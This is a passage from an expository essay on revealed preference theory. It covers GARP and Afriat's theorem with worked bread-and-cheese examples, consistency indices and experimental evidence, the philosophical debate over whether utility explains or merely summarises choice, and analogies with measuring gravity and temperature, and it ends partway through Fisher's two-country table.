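*p*<sub>t</sub>·*x*<sub>s</sub> ≤ *p*<sub>t</sub>·*x*<sub>t</sub>,

and a strict preference if *x*<sub>s</sub> would have cost less than *x*<sub>t</sub>. Purchases satisfy GARP if no chain of these preferences leads from a basket back to itself with a strict preference anywhere along the way. The shopper with two brands of bread goes round in a loop, but neither basket was ever cheaper than the other, so the loop contains no strict preference.

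### Afriat's theorem

Anyone who maximises a utility function that values more of each good will satisfy GARP. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that the reverse also holds for any finite list of purchases. According to the theorem as stated in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024), a consumer who maximises a continuous and increasing utility function could have made the purchases if and only if they contain no loop with a strict preference in it. GARP is therefore a complete test of this version of the theory.

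The theorem can also be put in terms of utility and money. The purchases satisfy GARP exactly when an economist can find a number *u*<sub>t</sub> and a positive number λ<sub>t</sub> for each occasion such that, for every pair of purchases,

*u*<sub>s</sub> ≤ *u*<sub>t</sub> + λ<sub>t</sub> (*p*<sub>t</sub>·*x*<sub>s</sub> − *p*<sub>t</sub>·*x*<sub>t</sub>).

Here *u*<sub>t</sub> is the utility of the basket, and λ<sub>t</sub> is the marginal utility of money on that occasion. The bracket is how much more basket *x*<sub>s</sub> would have cost than the basket the shopper chose. If it would have cost £1 more, its utility can be higher by at most λ<sub>t</sub>. If it would have cost £1 less, its utility must be lower by at least λ<sub>t</sub>, or the shopper would have done better to buy it and spend the pound on something else.

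For the consistent shopper, each day's basket would have cost £1 more on the other day than the basket they bought. The inequalities are therefore

*u*<sub>Mon</sub> ≤ *u*<sub>Tue</sub> + λ<sub>Tue</sub> and *u*<sub>Tue</sub> ≤ *u*<sub>Mon</sub> + λ<sub>Mon</sub>.

Setting both utilities to 4 and both λs to 1 satisfies them, because 4 is less than 5. For the inconsistent shopper, each day's basket would have cost £1 less on the other day, so the signs change:

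*u*<sub>Mon</sub> ≤ *u*<sub>Tue</sub> − λ<sub>Tue</sub> and *u*<sub>Tue</sub> ≤ *u*<sub>Mon</sub> − λ<sub>Mon</sub>.

Adding these together gives 0 ≤ −(λ<sub>Mon</sub> + λ<sub>Tue</sub>), which is impossible if money has any use on either day.

Once an economist has numbers that work, they can write down a utility function for every basket, including baskets the shopper has never bought:

*U*(*x*) = the smallest value, over all occasions *t*, of *u*<sub>t</sub> + λ<sub>t</sub> (*p*<sub>t</sub>·*x* − *p*<sub>t</sub>·*x*<sub>t</sub>).

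For the consistent shopper, Afriat's method gives each basket a utility equal to the smaller of loaves + 2 × cheese and 2 × loaves + cheese, which are the basket's costs at Monday's and Tuesday's prices. On Monday, nothing the shopper can buy for £4 has a utility above 4, and the basket they chose has a utility of exactly 4. The same is true on Tuesday. The method therefore takes utilities from the prices, as an observer can with a single purchase, but it uses every occasion at once and works only if the purchases satisfy GARP.

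Afriat's test avoids Jevons's difficulty with the marginal utility of money by asking whether any positive values for it, which may differ from one occasion to the next, would fit the person's choices. Jevons's first approximation is stricter because it holds the marginal utility of money constant. Unlike GARP, it doesn't allow a person to buy more of a good when only that good's price has risen, even if they have become richer in the meantime.

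If a shopper's choices pass the test, they can also be used to predict later purchases. Crawford and De Rock (2013), a survey of the empirical work, lists prediction among the method's main uses, alongside checking for consistency. Suppose that on Wednesday bread and cheese both cost £1, and the consistent shopper has £3. Each of their earlier baskets now costs exactly £3. If they bought two and a half loaves and half a piece of cheese, they would break GARP. That basket would have cost £3.50 on Monday, when they instead spent £4 on two loaves and one piece of cheese, and they could afford Monday's basket again on Wednesday. The same reasoning rules out any basket with more than two loaves or more than two pieces of cheese, so if the shopper spends all £3 and remains consistent, they will buy between one and two loaves and spend the rest on cheese. The prediction could easily turn out wrong,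 so Hyndman's complaint that Jevons had nothing to verify does not apply here.

The prediction is about the quantities a shopper buys, though. The shopper faces prices that are already set, and Afriat's theorem doesn't explain them. To explain why mutton sells for more than beef, an economist would still need to know the supply of each meat and how all buyers would respond to other prices.

### What a passing result leaves open

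Passing the test does not support Jevons's law of falling marginal utility. The law corresponds to concavity, which means that each further unit of a good adds no more utility than the one before. *Measuring Hidden Consumer Heterogeneity with Revealed Preferences* (2025) gives a version of Afriat's theorem that requires the utility function to be concave as well as increasing, but the condition on the purchases is still GARP. So whenever an increasing utility function fits a person's purchases, a concave one also fits, and ordinary shopping can never provide evidence against concavity.

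Two shoppers with very different wants can make the same choices. Ann's utility is the square of the number of loaves plus the square of the number of pieces of cheese. Her first loaf adds 1, her second 3 and her third 5, so her marginal utility rises. Ben's utility is the square root of the total number of items. If he buys only bread, his first loaf adds 1, his second about 0.41 and his third about 0.32. Ann spends everything on whichever good is cheaper, because she does best by having a lot of one thing. Ben also buys only the cheaper good, because he wants as many items as possible and doesn't care which they are. Their baskets are therefore identical unless bread and cheese cost the same. In that case Ben might buy a mixture and Ann would not, but her choice would still be consistent with Ben's utility function.

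Part of this was known long before Afriat. Moscati quotes the Russian economist Eugen Slutsky, who concluded in 1915 that it is impossible to deduce the signs of the second derivatives of utility from "the facts of conduct". We cannot tell from behaviour whether marginal utility rises or falls, since that depends on which numbers we use to represent the person's ranking. But Ann and Ben also have different rankings. Ann would rather have four loaves, or four pieces of cheese, than two of each, while Ben ranks all three equally. Hicks and Allen replaced falling marginal utility with the assumption that a person will give up less cheese for another loaf the more bread she has. This is false of Ann, who will give up more, yet no amount of shopping at fixed prices would contradict it.

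An experimenter could test whether a concave utility function fits Ann's preferences by offering her the three baskets directly, since no such function ranks the basket of four loaves and the basket of four pieces of cheese both above the basket with two of each. But this offer limits her to three baskets, whereas a shopper with an ordinary budget can buy any mixture the money will cover.

People can also pass the test without weighing anything up. A shopper who always spends half their money on bread and half on cheese, purely from habit, buys exactly what someone maximising the amount of bread multiplied by the amount of cheese would buy at any set of prices. Someone who buys nothing but bread will pass too. The test does not show whether a ranking found this way is what the person wants.

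GARP does little to test how well people time their spending. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) gives an example of someone who satisfies GARP but could clearly have saved money by buying the bigger basket when prices were lower. In effect, the test takes the amount spent on each occasion as given and checks only whether the person spent it well.

### Blaming a failure on changed tastes

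A failed test does not prove that the shopper chose badly. The shopper may have wanted cheese on Monday and lost the taste for it by Tuesday, so each day's purchase could be the best one for that day's tastes. The axioms all assume, as Marshall's demand schedule does, that tastes stay the same.

Hodgson (2012) goes much further in *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory*, arguing that the claim that people maximise their utility is unfalsifiable because nobody can observe utility. He says economists can fit the claim to any behaviour, even that of non-human organisms, and cannot establish without qualification that a particular behaviour is inconsistent. By contrast, he says the claim that people maximise visible payoffs such as money is false.

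Hodgson is right that an economist could rescue the theory from any failure, for example by counting Monday's cheese and Tuesday's cheese as different goods. The two purchases could then no longer conflict, because the shopper never had the chance to buy Tuesday's cheese on Monday. But the economist would also have to give up the prediction about Wednesday, because Wednesday's bread and cheese would be new goods too. Every shopping trip would again be a single purchase, which fits any theory. GARP tests the more specific claim that one unchanging ranking of a stated list of goods fits all the purchases. This claim can be false, as it is for the loop of bread, cheese and apples. Economists who defend it by changing the list of goods after each failure have gone back to the circular theory that Samuelson was trying to escape.

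An economist who finds a failure of consistency can describe it without mentioning tastes. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* points out that an explanation by changed preferences depends on something unobservable, whereas wasted money can be calculated from prices and quantities. The inconsistent shopper spent £10 on two baskets and could have had the same two for £8 by buying each on the other day. But calling the £2 wasted assumes that it didn't matter to the shopper which basket they bought on which day. Someone who badly wanted more cheese on Monday may have thought it worth an extra pound.

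### Measuring how far people fall short

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, so one careless purchase can count as much as many. Economists have therefore devised ways of measuring how serious a failure is, and *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) lists half a dozen. One of the oldest is Afriat's efficiency index. To calculate it, an economist counts another basket as affordable only if it would have cost no more than a fraction *e* of what the shopper spent on that occasion. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) defines the index as the largest *e* at which the violations disappear.

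The inconsistent shopper scores 0.8. On each day they spent £5, and the other day's basket would have cost £4. If *e* is 0.9, the pretended budget is £4.50, so the shopper could still have bought the other basket with money left over, and the contradiction remains. At 0.8, the pretended budget is £4, exactly the price of the other basket, so neither choice shows a strict preference and the purchases pass the test. The shopper in the loop scores only 0.5, since the item they passed over each day cost half as much as the one they bought.

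Afriat also proved in 1973 that purchases pass the loosened test at a given *e* exactly when they are rationalisable at that level of cost efficiency, as *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) explains. With a score of 0.8, some utility function ranks each basket at least as high as anything that would have cost at most 80 per cent as much. An economist can think of the other 20 per cent as a margin of error. But the index depends on the worst inconsistency, so someone who makes one bad mistake in fifty purchases can score lower than someone who makes many small ones.

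The money pump index measures how much a trader could gain from the inconsistency. A trader could buy two loaves and one piece of cheese on Monday for £4 and sell them to the inconsistent shopper on Tuesday for £5. They could also buy one loaf and two pieces of cheese for £4 at Tuesday's prices and sell them to the shopper for £5 when Monday's prices return. The total gain of £2 is 20 per cent of the £10 the shopper spends. The money pump index and the efficiency index give the same shortfall in this example, but they can differ when some steps in a loop waste more money than others.

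### How easily a random shopper passes

Most people who chose at random would pass the two-day test. Suppose a shopper has £5 on each day, at the prices in the first table, and divides it between bread and cheese at random, with every division equally likely. They fail only if each day's basket would have cost less than £5 on the other day. This is true of Monday's basket if they spent more than two-thirds of the money on cheese, and of Tuesday's if they spent more than two-thirds on bread. Each has a probability of one-third, so the chance of both is one in nine, and eight out of nine random shoppers pass.

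If the shopper has £15 on Tuesday instead of £5, no choice can fail the test. Every basket that uses up the £15 would have cost more than £5 on Monday, so Monday's purchase cannot contradict it. This often happens outside the laboratory. When incomes grow from year to year and relative prices hardly change, people can buy almost anything they could have bought the year before, so the test has little chance of detecting inconsistent choices.

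More purchases make the test harder to pass by chance if the prices vary enough. Suppose the random shopper faces each of the two £5 budgets 25 times. They pass only if they avoid the expensive habit completely on at least one of the two sets of prices, and the chance of this is less than one in ten thousand. Stephen Bronars made this kind of calculation a standard check in 1987. He simulated shoppers who choose at random from the real shoppers' budgets, and took the proportion who fail as the power of the test.

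Timothy Beatty and Ian Crawford used a related measure in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?* (2011). They took the proportion of households that pass and subtracted the proportion of all possible purchases that would also pass. If 95 per cent of real shoppers passed the two-day test, for example, the result would be only about 6 percentage points, because 89 per cent of random shoppers would pass anyway. In a large survey of Spanish households, they found that almost all passed, but almost any other purchases within the same budgets would have passed too, so the high pass rate was very weak evidence for the theory.

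### Evidence from experiments and supermarkets

Early attempts to test demand theory used market data. In the 1930s, Henry Schultz, an economist at Chicago, compared Slutsky's restrictions with statistical demand curves for several commodities. According to Moscati, Schultz's findings did not refute the theory but certainly didn't support it. A market demand curve adds together the purchases of many people with different tastes and incomes, so it can violate the restrictions even if every buyer is consistent. An experimenter can avoid this problem by giving one person many budgets in a short time, and can also choose prices that make the test hard to pass.

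Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, did this with 1,182 adults from a panel of Dutch households. Each person divided a budget between two accounts 25 times, at a new exchange rate each time, knowing that they would receive only one of the accounts and that each was equally likely. Someone who disliked risk could keep the accounts nearly equal, and someone willing to gamble could put more in the cheaper one. The average efficiency score was 0.88, which means that budgets had to shrink by about 12 per cent on average to remove the inconsistencies.

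The scores varied a good deal, and a score one standard deviation higher went with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth. The association held when the researchers allowed for income and education. They concluded that the experiment measures a decision-making ability that also matters outside it. The result is a correlation, so it does not show that consistency made anyone richer. A participant could also score a perfect 1 while choosing badly. Always putting everything in the same account would be completely consistent, but whenever that account was the more expensive one, the other offered the same chance of a larger payment.

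When people make more choices, few of them pass. *GARP-EFM* (2026), a paper on predicting purchases, applies GARP to a portfolio-choice experiment by Ahn and colleagues, in which 154 people each made 50 choices at varying prices. Only 20 of them, or 13 per cent, satisfied the axiom over all 50. Fifty choices make 1,225 pairs, and one inconsistent pair is enough to fail. For the other 134 people, no fixed utility function that values more of each asset fits all their choices. Economists who still use one are treating it as an approximation, and should say how good it is.

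*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) compares people's consistency scores in experiments with scores calculated from supermarket scanner data. Scores from experimental tasks about risk, sharing with others and food were moderately correlated with one another, but they did not correlate with the supermarket scores. This makes it harder to treat consistency as one general ability, as Choi and colleagues did. The supermarket scores may be worse measurements, since shop prices vary less than an experimenter's and a household's groceries may reflect several people's tastes. When the researchers made further assumptions about how people shop, different scores from the scanner data agreed much better. Even so, an economist who wants to infer a person's ranking from their groceries cannot rely on that person's experimental score, and has to test the grocery purchases for consistency.

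## The reply that utility only summarises choice

A shopper who divides their money by habit can pass every test of consistency, so a pass doesn't show that a ranking in the shopper's mind caused the purchases. Some economists reply that this doesn't matter, because they use a utility function only to describe compactly what a person chooses, not as the cause. If utility is only a description, the circularity objection doesn't apply. An economist who works out a description from someone's choices and then applies it to the same choices may be repeating themselves, but they aren't giving a circular explanation of those choices, because they aren't explaining them at all.

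### From Pareto's scale of preference to a record of choices

Pareto took the first step when he replaced measurable utility with a scale of preference, the order in which a person ranks baskets of goods. Levy and Peart (2016), in *The Inscrutability of the Mind*, quote Hicks and Allen's judgement that Pareto probably did nothing more important. Marshall and Walras had thought anyone with enough facts could measure utility. According to Hicks and Allen, Pareto proved that an economist can construct the scale from observable conduct but cannot derive any particular utility function from that scale.

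Pareto still thought the scale described something in the mind. In a passage that Levy and Peart reprint, he attacks the philosopher Herbert Spencer for trying to prove that people get more pleasure themselves when they attend to the enjoyment of others. Pareto imagines telling a man eating a chicken that he would enjoy it more if he gave half to his neighbour. The man answers that he has tried this and gets more pleasure from the whole chicken. Pareto says that nobody can prove him wrong, because each person is "the sole judge" of what they like.

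Pareto learns about a man's feelings from what the man says, and the man is an authority on them. But an economist who used an ordinal scale to explain purchases, with those purchases as the only evidence for it, would face the same objection as Jevons. Ordinal utility claims less about the mind than cardinal utility does, but the circularity objection doesn't depend on how precise the numbers are.

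The British economist I. M. D. Little went further in 1949. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, quotes his answer to someone who doubts that a map made only from market behaviour can explain that behaviour. Little replied that a map of England is made only from its terrain, and that it really does explain the terrain. A map does this in the sense that it shows a traveller how the roads and rivers fit together, but it did not put the rivers there and does not explain why they bend.

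Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a view of this kind in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), a reply to researchers who wanted to use evidence from neuroscience to criticise and improve economic models. They use "maximises utility" only to describe how someone chooses. A brain scan that showed no sign of anyone comparing utilities would not count against the theory, because the theory is not about brains. It also does not distinguish a choice that makes someone happy from one they make out of duty or on impulse.

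*Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences* (Vredenburgh 2023) quotes a passage in which the game theorist Ken Binmore imagines a woman called Pandora who chooses *b* over *a*. Binmore says that economists describe her as preferring *b*, and give it the larger utility number, because she chooses it. He denies that she chooses *b* because it has more utility, or even because she prefers it. He calls the belief that people choose an option because it has more utility the "Causal Utility Fallacy". Jevons commits this fallacy when he says that his corn-holder keeps trading because ten pounds of corn are less useful to him than a pound of beef.

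Don Ross, a philosopher and economist, leaves the mind out of his account of utility because he thinks psychologists study how individuals reach decisions, while economists study how behaviour changes when incentives change. For Ross, an economic agent is anything that behaves consistently enough for a utility function to describe it. An insect might qualify more easily than a person, whose tastes and habits change over a lifetime.

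The philosopher Johanna Thoma argues that people choose in many ways, sometimes from habit or impulse, sometimes after long thought or from a sense of obligation. Researchers have also fitted the theory to the behaviour of rats and pigeons, which presumably choose in other ways again. An economist who treats the process of choosing as a black box can apply one theory to all these cases, as long as the choices are consistent. Thoma's argument does not rely on a general suspicion of talk about the mind.

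### The guest who leaves the last apple

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gave an example in which consistency itself is hard to judge from behaviour. A guest at dinner takes an apple from a full bowl, but takes nothing when only one apple is left, because it would be rude to take the last one. The two choices seem inconsistent, since no single ranking can put an apple both above and below nothing. Yet the guest likes apples as much as ever and has made no mistake.

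Sen concluded that choices, unlike statements, can only contradict each other in light of what the person is trying to achieve. A guest who wants fruit but also wants to be polite has a good reason to leave the last apple, while a guest who only wants fruit has none. If Sen is right, an economist needs some idea of the guest's aims before calling the guest's choices inconsistent.

A defender of revealed preference can describe the options more finely, so that "an apple from a full bowl" and "the last apple" are different options. The guest can then prefer the first to taking nothing, and prefer taking nothing to the second. But without a limit on such descriptions, this is the same defence as counting Monday's cheese and Tuesday's cheese as different goods.

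Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that economists must describe options in a way that fits what the person believes about them. She adds that the description should include any feature that the person notices and that would change their choice. An economist can still test such a description. If the guest leaves the apple because it is the last one, they should also leave the last pear and the last biscuit, and might well take the apple once everyone else has gone home. If they take the last pear, the economist needs a different description.

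The economist will probably come up with these tests by thinking about good manners, so motives still play a part in the investigation. This isn't a serious problem for Thoma's view, since a guess about someone's motives can suggest an experiment without becoming part of the theory. But an economist who has seen only the two bowls and has no such guess might just as well conclude that the guest wasn't hungry the second time.

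### Romeo's false belief

Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, argues that choices reveal preferences only to someone who knows what the chooser believes. For example, Romeo finds Juliet in the tomb, thinks she is dead and drinks poison, but she is alive and about to wake up. An observer who looked only at the options Romeo really had would conclude that he preferred death to life with Juliet, when he actually preferred death to life without her.

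Hausman, in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, borrows an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala. Vincent eats at Pizza Bella Napoli because he prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio. Tony prefers Vesuvio but goes to Bella Napoli because he wrongly believes that Vesuvio is closed. The two men make the same choice but have opposite preferences. An observer has one piece of evidence, the choice, and two unknowns, preference and belief. Jevons had much the same problem with the marginal utility of money.

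Thoma answers by describing the options as the chooser sees them. Tony then picks from a list that leaves out Vesuvio, and Romeo picks between death and life without Juliet. Thoma calls this a limited mentalism, because economists must now say something about people's beliefs. She thinks they can still treat a preference as a choice between options and ignore the feelings and motives that produced it.

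Hausman replies that Tony and Vincent no longer make the same choice on this account, because one chooses Bella Napoli when Vesuvio is available and the other chooses it when it isn't. Anyone watching them walk in would see no difference, so the objects of choice are no longer observable. He also thinks economists who try to find out what people believe will have to assume something about what they want. If Tony walks past Vesuvio without trying the door, this suggests he thinks it is closed, but only if we already know he would rather eat there. Hausman allows that Thoma could leave finding out what people believe to others.

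How much Thoma gives up depends on the choice. A shopper can read the prices of bread and cheese, so it is fairly safe to assume that they know what they are buying. That assumption is less safe for insurance. Someone who turns down flood insurance may not mind the risk, or may not know that the river can reach the house. An economist who treats the refusal as a preference for going uninsured will wrongly expect a person who didn't know about the risk to refuse again after seeing a flood map.

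A further disagreement concerns choices that nobody has made. Hausman's example is that he has never had to choose between bran flakes and toast with marmalade. If preferences are actual choices, we can't learn from his past breakfasts which he prefers. If they are the choices he would make, he is disposed to pick one of the two when he believes that both are available. Hausman says that a disposition that depends on a belief is already a mental preference. Thoma's defenders could accept that he has this disposition but deny that it is a mental preference, since knowing that he would pick the toast doesn't explain why he would.

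### Whether economics needs mental states

Franz Dietrich and Christian List, who work on the philosophy of economics, think that preferences are real mental states. They compare preferences to electrons, which physicists cannot see but accept because theories that include them fit the evidence so well. They also point out that psychologists and linguists gave up trying to explain behaviour without the mind. For example, children learning to talk often make some grammatical mistakes but hardly ever make others that seem just as possible, which is difficult to explain if they are only responding to what they hear, without any inner capacity for language.

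Dietrich and List's view does not require people to deliberate. They are functionalists, so they identify a mental state by what it does rather than what it is made of. If something in an animal or a person combines with beliefs to produce choices in the way that desires do, it counts as a preference. Thoma concedes that functionalists can therefore apply the theory as widely as she does. If preferences in economic models do work like desires, functionalists have answered her argument for the black box.

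She denies that they do, and uses her own breakfasts to explain why. Her flatmate sees her drink coffee one morning and tea the next, although both were available on both days. He knows that she prefers the taste of coffee, but on the second day she had an important meeting and wanted to stay calm. That explains her choices well, but an economist cannot put "prefers coffee to tea" into a model, because the second morning would contradict it. The options have to be something like "coffee on a morning with no important meeting, when there is plenty of milk and no hurry".

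Thoma doubts that people have formed attitudes to such detailed options before they choose. The tea drinker likes coffee but wanted to stay calm, and these two simple desires are enough to explain her choice. An economist who adds a mental preference for the whole detailed option makes a doubtful claim about her mind without explaining the choice any better. The economist can still infer from patterns in her choices that she likes coffee.

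Hausman answers that choices are no more detailed than desires. An observer sees only that Thoma drinks coffee one day and tea the next. If the economist adds meetings to the model, it will still fail on a quiet morning when she has a sore throat and wants tea. Every model leaves out some circumstances that could matter, whether economists regard its preferences as mental states or as choices.

This reply weakens Thoma's case against mental preferences, but it does not restore the kind of explanation Jevons wanted. Hausman himself says that if economists had only preferences between the immediate options, they would have to answer every question about why someone chose *x* by saying that the person preferred *x*. He avoids this by deriving preferences between actions from beliefs about their consequences and preferences between those consequences. Thoma drank tea because she thought it would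 keep her calmer and she wanted to be calm, which explains her choice in a way that a number attached to "tea on the morning of a meeting" does not.

### What a summary can predict and explain

A description of past choices can be very useful for prediction. We would predict the same Wednesday basket for the consistent shopper whether they had weighed up every option or had never thought about it. That prediction assumes that the pattern will continue. If an economist saw Thoma only on mornings without meetings, a utility function that ranked coffee above tea would fit every observation but wrongly predict coffee on the morning of a meeting. Her flatmate would predict correctly because he knows why she chooses each drink.

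Predictions are harder still when the new options are unlike the old ones. In Hausman's example, knowing how someone voted between two candidates last time is little help in predicting how they will vote between two new ones, unless it reveals what they think of the policies and personalities involved. People also have preferences about things they can't choose. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, Hausman imagines a man called Marty who prefers that no hurricane strikes Puerto Rico. Game theorists need preferences of this sort because the outcome of a game depends on what the other players do, so nobody can simply pick it. In *How mindless is standard economics really?*, Burkhard Schipper makes the related argument, against Gul and Pesendorfer, that standard economics has content that no general choice procedure could reveal.

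The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (2020) that revealed preferences can explain choices as well as predict them. She calls the circularity charge the "no self-explanation objection" and answers that we can explain something by showing how it fits into a wider pattern. Finding one utility function that fits both of the consistent shopper's purchases is informative in this way, because no sensible function fits both of the inconsistent shopper's. But while it shows that Monday's and Tuesday's baskets fit the same pattern, it doesn't show what led the shopper to buy either.

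Vredenburgh later argues that behavioural dispositions can be causes. Her example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregated neighbourhoods, in which she calls the two groups dogs and cats. Each animal lives in a square on a grid and stays there if the fraction of its neighbours from its own group meets a threshold. Otherwise it moves to the nearest empty square where the threshold is met. When the groups are about the same size and have the same threshold, a threshold below one-third leaves a random pattern, while one above one-third produces segregation. So dogs and cats end up living apart even if every animal is content for up to six in ten of its neighbours to be from the other group.

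The thresholds are only rules about who moves and when. The model would give the same result whether they came from dislike of the other group or from a wish for familiar company. Vredenburgh argues that the thresholds still help to cause the segregation, because changing them would change the pattern. This seems right for the neighbourhood as a whole, but it is less helpful for a particular dog. We already knew that the dog was disposed to move in such circumstances, and we still want to know what it disliked about staying.

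The same argument can defend part of Jevons's explanation of prices. Suppose an economist learns from past years how much corn people buy at each price. This year the harvest fails, and the economist uses the old figures to work out how far the price must rise before buyers want no more corn than there is. The explanation is not circular, because neither the old figures nor the size of the harvest is inferred from this year's price. But it needs only a list of quantities and prices, and calling that list a utility function adds nothing. Economists who treat utility as a summary of choices can therefore largely accept Hyndman's complaint that Jevons had only restated supply and demand.

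Economists who treat utility as only a summary of choice can no longer use Jevons's explanation that people will pay less for additional corn because their hunger fades as they eat. A summary of purchases doesn't show how hungry the buyers were, so an economist who explains the purchases by hunger needs evidence other than choice.

### Choosing something and being better off with it

Economists also use utility to judge whether a policy makes people better off. Gul and Pesendorfer defend the standard way of doing this in a passage that the economist Noah Smith quotes on his blog, Noahpinion (2015). They write that welfare economics "takes agents' preferences as given" and evaluates how well economic institutions perform. They call it social activism to recommend that a person change their preferences, or that an authority step in on the person's behalf.

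Smith objects that choices alone do not produce a measure of welfare. Someone has to decide how to combine different people's choices, and adding up their utilities with equal weights is as much a judgement as any other method. Gul and Pesendorfer's position is easiest to defend when everyone affected would choose the change, as when the corn-holder and the beef-holder agree to trade. But most policies have losers, and a summary of each person's choices doesn't show how much one person's loss matters compared with another's gain.

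Even for one person, a summary of choices doesn't show what makes them better off. Suppose a smoker buys a packet of cigarettes every day. A utility function can record that they choose the cigarettes over anything else they could buy with the money, and can predict that they will buy another packet tomorrow. But the function would be the same whether they enjoy every cigarette or have wanted to stop for years. To conclude that the cigarettes make the smoker better off, an economist also has to assume that people generally choose what is good for them. This may often be true, but the purchases cannot support it if "prefers" means only "chooses", because then even smokers who want to stop prefer to smoke.

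Pareto's principle that each person is the sole judge of what they like does not show that their choices reveal what they like. A man who hates spinach may eat it every day because his doctor told him to. He is still the best judge of whether he likes it, but an economist who inferred his tastes from what he eats would wrongly conclude that he does.

Treating preferences as mental states does not fill this gap either. Hausman describes a woman, Abigail, who wants the Republicans to win the Senate although she would be better off if the Democrats did. Her preference is not contradictory, because people care about more than their own interests. His view does at least allow an economist to ask separately what Abigail wants and whether she would benefit from it, and to treat her choices as evidence of what she wants.

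On Thoma's account, Romeo's choice is consistent, because he ranked death above life without Juliet and acted on that ranking. A friend who reached the tomb in time to stop him would need to know that Romeo would rather live with Juliet than die. Romeo believed Juliet was dead, so he never saw himself as choosing between those two options, and his drinking the poison cannot reveal which he preferred.

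## The reply that utility is a hidden cause with several effects

If utility is a real state of mind that makes people buy things, it probably has other effects too, and an economist who measures it by one effect can check the result against another. For example, someone who wanted to know whether Romeo would rather live with Juliet than die could have asked him or read his letters. His words, like his choice, would be evidence of his feelings. Jevons's comparison of the will with a pendulum suggests that economists could use evidence of this kind.

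### Gravity has more than one effect

A physicist who had only ever seen one pendulum could define gravity as whatever makes it swing, work out the strength of gravity from the swing, and then explain the swing by that strength. This would be as circular as Jevons's reasoning about beef and mutton. Gravity is a good explanation because the same figure turns up elsewhere. A pendulum one metre long takes about 2.006 seconds to swing there and back, and for small swings the strength of gravity is

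*g* = 4π² × length / time² ≈ 39.48 / 4.024 ≈ 9.81 metres per second per second.

If that is right, a stone dropped from 4.9 metres should land after one second, and it does. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the centre of the Earth as we are. If gravity weakens with the square of the distance, as Isaac Newton proposed, the Moon should accelerate towards the Earth at 9.81 / 60², or about 0.0027 metres per second per second. Astronomers can also calculate this acceleration from the size and period of the Moon's orbit, and they get 0.0027 again, although this result, like the stone's fall, could have contradicted the prediction.

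A second way of measuring utility would give economists a similar test. If the shopper who bought loaves at £2 and cheese at £4 was choosing well, the last piece of cheese had about twice the utility of the last loaf. If the second measure also gave a ratio of two to one, the match would support both the theory and the new measure. A ratio of one to one could mean that the shopper chose badly, that the new measure is faulty, or that prices and the new measure reflect different things.

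Jevons had one other source of evidence. He held that we know the basic laws of economics "immediately by intuition", for example that people's wants are satisfied sooner or later and that long work becomes more and more painful. But intuition shows only whether marginal utility rises or falls, and Jevons wanted numbers. The history of measurement encouraged him, because the earliest makers of thermometers had no better fixed point than the heat of the sun's rays, yet by his time scientists could measure tiny fractions of a degree. He also quoted the mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who thought that without the balance our idea of weight might be as vague as our idea of talent or prudence. De Morgan wrote that we are well assured the balance works and set aside how we are assured ("how, it matters not here"), but for utility that is the main difficulty.

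### How scientists came to trust thermometers

Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) studies how scientists learned to test thermometers without relying on the thermometers themselves. Scientists cannot see temperature, so they need a rule for turning something they can see, such as the height of a liquid in a tube, into a temperature. To check the rule, they would have to compare the heights with the true temperatures, which nobody knows without a thermometer. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, meaning measurement that depends on a law. For the same reason, Jevons could not check his rule for turning prices into marginal utilities.

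The choice of rule mattered. NYU's lecture notes *Inventing Temperature* reproduce these readings from Chang's book, for thermometers that agree at the freezing and boiling points of water.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

One response is that each kind of thermometer defines its own sort of temperature, so there is no disagreement to settle. Economists who treat utility as a summary of choice take a similar view. A realist, who thinks temperature exists apart from the instruments, believes at most one kind of thermometer can be right and has to find out which.

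Henri Victor Regnault, a nineteenth-century French experimenter, made progress on this without what Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* calls "an unquestionable starting point". He required only that thermometers of the same type agree. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass matched at 0 and 100 degrees but gave different readings at high temperatures. Thermometers that used the expansion of air agreed closely, even when he filled them with air at different densities. This gave him a reason to prefer air to mercury without knowing any true temperature, though it did not prove that air expands evenly as it warms.

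Potters and metalworkers had the same problem with furnaces too hot for ordinary thermometers. The English potter Josiah Wedgwood judged the heat by how much small pieces of clay shrank. His critics used other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. NYU's notes quote Chang as saying that each of the critics' standards was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was "their agreement with each other".

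Chang calls this kind of gradual improvement epistemic iteration. As The HPS Podcast summarises it, people start from an imperfect position and use what they learn to correct it. People had some trust in early thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot and cold. Later, they trusted thermometers over their own skin. For example, a deep cellar feels warm in winter and cool in summer, but we now accept that its temperature hardly changes. If utility is like temperature, choices could serve as a rough first guide, as sensations of hot and cold did, and better measures might one day correct them.

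### Fisher's two countries

Irving Fisher found it remarkable that Jevons doubted anyone could measure utility, since Jevons had claimed that economics had more numerical data than any other science. In *A Statistical Method for Measuring "Marginal Utility"* (1927), Fisher proposed a way to measure the marginal utility of money, the quantity Jevons lacked. He imagined two countries, Oddland and Evenland, with similar families and goods but different prices. Food costs a third more in Oddland than in Evenland, and rents are three times as high.

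Fisher starts with a family in Evenland and sets its marginal utility of money at 1. He then looks in Oddland for one family that buys the same food and another that rents the same housing.

| Family | Country | Shares with the Evenland family | Price of the shared item | Marginal utility of a dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenland family | Evenland | | 1 | 1 |
| Poorer Oddland family | Oddland | Food | 4/3 | 0.75 |
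| Richer Oddland family | Oddland | Housing | 3 | 0.33 |

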